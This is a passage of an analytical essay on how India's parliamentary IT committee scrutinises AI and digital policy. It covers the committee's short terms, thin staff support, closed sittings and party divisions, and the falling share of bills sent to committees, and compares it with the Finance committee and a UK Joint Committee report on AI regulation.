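Short terms partly explain why the committee's reviews are weak. Its year begins in late September, but it often starts work later. Some committees settled their 2025-26 subjects only in mid-November, according to PRS Legislative Research, and the Home Affairs committee's list came out in late January, almost four months into its year. The IT committee was quicker in 2026. Even so, a member who learns how model testing works this winter may be on the railways committee next winter. However, most of the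 IT committee's members are reappointed, so the annual term can explain only part of the weakness.

Thin research support probably matters more for AI. The committee's staff have to cover postal property as well as machine learning, and they depend heavily on what ministries send them. As a result, the committee printed two incompatible forecasts of AI's contribution to the economy in its March 2026 report. In its August follow-up on fake news, it also welcomed the deepfake rules as a "draft" when they had been in force since February. A junior researcher without AI expertise could have caught either mistake in an afternoon.

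Closed sittings make such mistakes more likely, because outsiders who could spot an out-of-date answer from a ministry don't see it until the report is published. The usual defence is that members talk more frankly and follow the party line less when no one is filming them. That may well be true when the subject is postal property, but it is less convincing for social media, where somebody leaked the questions to reporters the same evening. Members still grandstanded, and there was no public record of the sitting.

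Members also follow the party line in committee. In 2020, Dubey, who now chairs the committee, was among the members who objected when Tharoor, then the chair, decided to call Facebook. ThePrint's *Parliamentary standing committees* notes that Tharoor complained to the Speaker about "disparaging remarks" by Dubey, who in turn accused him of violating Parliament's rules.

After news organisations reported that Pegasus spyware had been used against Indian journalists and politicians, the committee called officials from three ministries to a meeting on 28 July 2021 to discuss data security. BJP members came but refused to sign the attendance register, which left the meeting without a quorum, and the officials stayed away. The committee had the formal powers it needed but could not hold the meeting. With a BJP chair, the risk is instead that an inquiry that embarrasses the government never reaches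 the agenda.

Parliament makes little use of the reports that do come out. Neither house has to debate them, and both can pass a law on a subject without asking the committee that has studied it. The committee began studying data privacy in April 2018 and did not adopt a report until 26 July 2023. Several opposition members walked out in protest because the report supported a data protection bill that nobody had formally sent to the committee. Parliament passed the bill two weeks later. That December, both houses passed the Telecommunications Act, which now governs shutdowns, within four days, also without sending it to the committee.

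That was normal for the period. By PRS's count, Parliament sent 71 per cent of bills to committees in 2009-14 but only 16 per cent in 2019-24. This probably limits the committee's influence more than any of its internal problems. A committee reviewing a bill can propose changes to particular clauses when ministers need votes, whereas ministers can put off reading advice that isn't tied to a bill.

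### What the committee does get

In January 2026, Dubey said that the committee makes suggestions and the government decides, according to Asianet Newsable's *Parliamentary panel on IT to present report on AI in Budget Session* (2026). He also promised to deliver the AI report during that Budget Session, and he did.

The better argument for the committee is that it uncovers information. Its shutdown inquiry put on record what people could previously only suspect, that the central government wasn't counting shutdowns, and campaigners and lawyers could then quote the finding. Its budget reports also put spending on record, and outsiders know from one of them how slowly the IndiaAI Mission was using its budget.

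The committee can apply pressure by setting a short deadline and meeting again when it expires, which is much harder to ignore than a paragraph in a report. It did this at a recent telecommunications hearing on 5G "slicing", which lets an operator reserve part of its network for certain customers. Members asked whether slicing would leave prepaid users with a worse service, and one pointed out that these users make up about 90 per cent of the market. The committee gave the telecommunications department and TRAI 25 days to respond and planned to meet again then, according to *Parliamentary panel questions impact of 5G slicing on net neutrality*.

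The committee discussed net neutrality at five sittings in 2015. The PRS log lists no draft report on it, yet in February 2016 TRAI banned operators from charging different prices for different websites. More than a million people had written to TRAI by then, so I would not credit the committee with the ban. But officials who expect questions from members of Parliament may prepare better answers, and sometimes better policies. Russell and Benton thought this anticipation was among the most important effects of committees in Britain, and it is almost impossible to measure. It is also a convenient argument for a committee with little else to show, so I would not give it much weight without an example of an official who changed plans for this reason.

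Outside groups can also use the committee, which can summon people they cannot, such as the Home Secretary. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2022) describes the committee as an important forum for raising issues with the ministries it oversees, and SFLC.in sent it questions for the August 2026 hearing with social media companies.

On AI safety, the committee will probably achieve more by asking for numbers than by recommending principles. MeitY can accept a principle such as "AI should be safe" in one line, but it would have to do more work to answer a request to report, by a set date, how many models the Safety Institute has tested.

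### The Finance committee and the British example

The IT committee has 17 subjects to review, far fewer than the Finance committee's 46 for 2026-27. IANS reported that the Finance committee's list includes currency management, health insurance, "virtual digital assets" such as cryptocurrency, and the prospects and problems of AI in finance. Even at one subject a month, that committee would need almost four years to cover them all.

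It is a productive committee. The Lok Sabha's *Parliamentary Committee Reports* lists two of its subject reports dated 2 December 2025, on the insolvency law and the National Statistical Commission. But a list that long can only be a set of options. It lets the chair take up whatever becomes urgent, and it tells a bank or a ministry very little about what to prepare for. Outsiders can hold the Home Affairs committee to its list, because it chose just eight subjects for 2025-26, including AI-based fraud, as Daily Excelsior's *Parliamentary Panel On Home To Focus On Issues Of Internal Security* reported.

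Britain offers a closer comparison on AI. On 14 September 2026, its Joint Committee on Human Rights, which also draws members from both houses of Parliament, published a report calling for an AI law and an independent regulator that could take dangerous systems off the market. The report also called for a ban on developing very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, including by escaping human control. It has 59 numbered findings, which the committee divided into 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). India's committee could separate its recommendations from its conclusions in the same way, which would make its acceptance rates more informative.

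British ministers had two months to answer, compared with the three that Indian ministries normally get. British committees also usually take evidence in public, and the members of most House of Commons committees serve for a whole parliament instead of a year. These practices make it easier to see what a committee asked for and whether ministers avoided answering, but they don't make ministers act. The British government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, and more than two years later the committee was still asking for the bill.
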